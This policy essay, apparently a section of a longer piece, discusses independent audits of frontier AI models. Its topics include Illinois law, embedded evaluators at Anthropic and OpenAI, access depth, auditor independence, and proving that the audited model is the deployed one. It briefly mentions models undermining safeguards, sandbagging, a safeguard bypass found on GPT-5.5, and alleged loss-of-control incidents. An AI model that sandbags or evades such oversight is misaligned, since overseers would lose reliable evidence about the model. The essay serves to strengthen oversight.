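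The audit examines the company more than the model. Developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether they comply with the section of the law on these frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, according to Wilson Sonsini. If a framework requires tests before every release, an auditor could confirm that the tests took place without checking that the tested weights are the ones now in use.

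Developers must also publish a report before they deploy a new or "substantially modified" model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But the next audit could be almost a year away, and a provider that updates its model every week might argue that no single change is substantial. The public sees only a "high-level summary" of the audit, which the developer must post within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

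In July 2026, the laws on advanced AI in California and New York didn't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the inspectors. AB 1405, as introduced, would require AI auditors to enrol in a public register and let people report misconduct by auditors. The register would help customers identify an auditor, but not the model the auditor examined. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and certification would give developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. Neither version would require developers to seek an audit.

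### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their companies' safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that questions about funding, access and reporting remained open.

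Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already promised more that month, when he committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, speak to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

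On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started receiving this access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see the model's architecture, legally privileged information or customer data, so they can't look for misbehaviour in customers' real conversations. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less; for example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

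OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They involve four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| METR | misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | the first phase covers only that run |
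| Transluce | the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | it can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | the inner workings of models during training | its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI won't confirm something. It can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which at least lets readers judge how much is missing.

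In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that OpenAI's evaluator pilots fall well short of what Altman promised. The pilots are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had also asked to study internal incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its evaluators get "deep access" and that this is only the first phase.

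Interviews also depend on how freely employees feel they can talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. CNBC quotes one of the two, Mikita Balesni, as saying that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

Embedded evaluators can follow a model through its updates more closely than an annual auditor can. With access to deployment records, they could also check which version customers receive.

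### How much access an audit needs

The case for deep access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024), which argued that questioning a model reveals too little. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to a prompt will push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. In the sandbagging game, retraining worked better than questioning. The paper also called for auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, because these show where to look for faults.

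Deep access doesn't help inspectors much, though, if they have the wrong version of the model. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew, tested GPT-4 before its release. It said that to judge the model reliably, it would need to test the final version and do its own further training, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. A similar problem arose in April 2026, when AISI found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness, but AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the released version was safer than the one AISI had examined.

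Developers reply that deep access could expose their trade secrets. But the information a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, may be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports. The talks also covered whether company staff should watch the evaluators at work, and whether evaluators embedded at one company should be barred from working at another at the same time. Because there are so few experienced evaluators, barring them in this way could leave some developers with nobody suitable.

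Theft is a more serious worry. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of theft is a good reason not to send weights to an auditor's office, but a much weaker reason to keep auditors away from weights that stay on the developer's machines. Protected hardware like that in *Attestable Audits* could reduce the risk further.

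The largest developers can probably afford outside scrutiny. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation over five years, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A small developer might struggle to pay for the same scrutiny, but Illinois exempts small developers from its audits. Even with enough money and access, inspections are limited by the quality of the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about untested settings.

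### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses the auditor, so an auditor that reports a serious failure may lose next year's contract to a more lenient competitor. This pressure is stronger when an auditor has few clients. An audit firm with two large AI developers as clients, each paying the same fee, risks half its income from these audits if it upsets one of them. The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but this presumably doesn't cover the audit fee, since the auditor has to be paid.

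According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work of its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to Accenture, and Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Accenture could therefore lose far more than an evaluation contract if Anthropic were unhappy with Faculty's findings. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

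Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. That removes the fee, but the company still decides who gets access. A nonprofit whose reputation and donations depend on access to the latest models also has a reason to avoid conflict with the company.

The Commission can appoint experts without the provider's approval. Before appointing one, it must consider shared ownership and staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object if an expert doesn't meet the criteria, but it can't choose a replacement. METR, Apollo and Transluce have some of the most relevant experience, but they now have agreements with the companies that the Commission might want them to inspect.

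A regulator could also charge every developer a fee to fund audits and choose the auditors itself. In a lawsuit, the government can hire its own experts and ask the court to order disclosure. California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that it says show a loss of control. But a lawsuit usually starts after the damage is done and may take years.

### What a clause on the deployed model would need

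The EU's evaluation rules don't require proof that the inspected model is the deployed one. The White House accord is voluntary, so it can't compel such proof, and an audit of compliance with a framework, as in Illinois, can be completed without it. The Commission may not need a new law to close this gap, since each of its decisions requesting access sets the conditions and could require this proof.

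The clause would first have to define the system, including the parts around the weights, and require the provider to list every version in use. Suppose the travel company's provider sends 97% of requests to the audited model and 3% to an experimental one. A statement that "the audited model is deployed" would be true, but it would mislead the customers whose requests go to the experimental model.

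The clause would also have to say what counts as evidence. A signed declaration is easy to produce, and a regulator can punish the signer if it is false. Since a provider that owns the machines may be able to forge an attestation, inspectors should also be able to choose servers without notice, hash the weights themselves, and compare the model's answers with those they get as ordinary customers.

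The provider would also have to keep dated records of each version. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement, and sometimes later, so it may need to know in 2031 which weights the provider was using to serve customers in 2026. If the Commission has the provider exclude inspectors' activity from its logs, the inspectors should keep their own record of the version they tested.

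Finally, the clause would have to say which changes require a new audit, and allow for emergencies. A provider that discovers a dangerous fault shouldn't have to wait for an auditor before fixing it. The clause could let the provider release the fix at once, report it within 72 hours and have it tested afterwards, with the audit marked as out of date until then.
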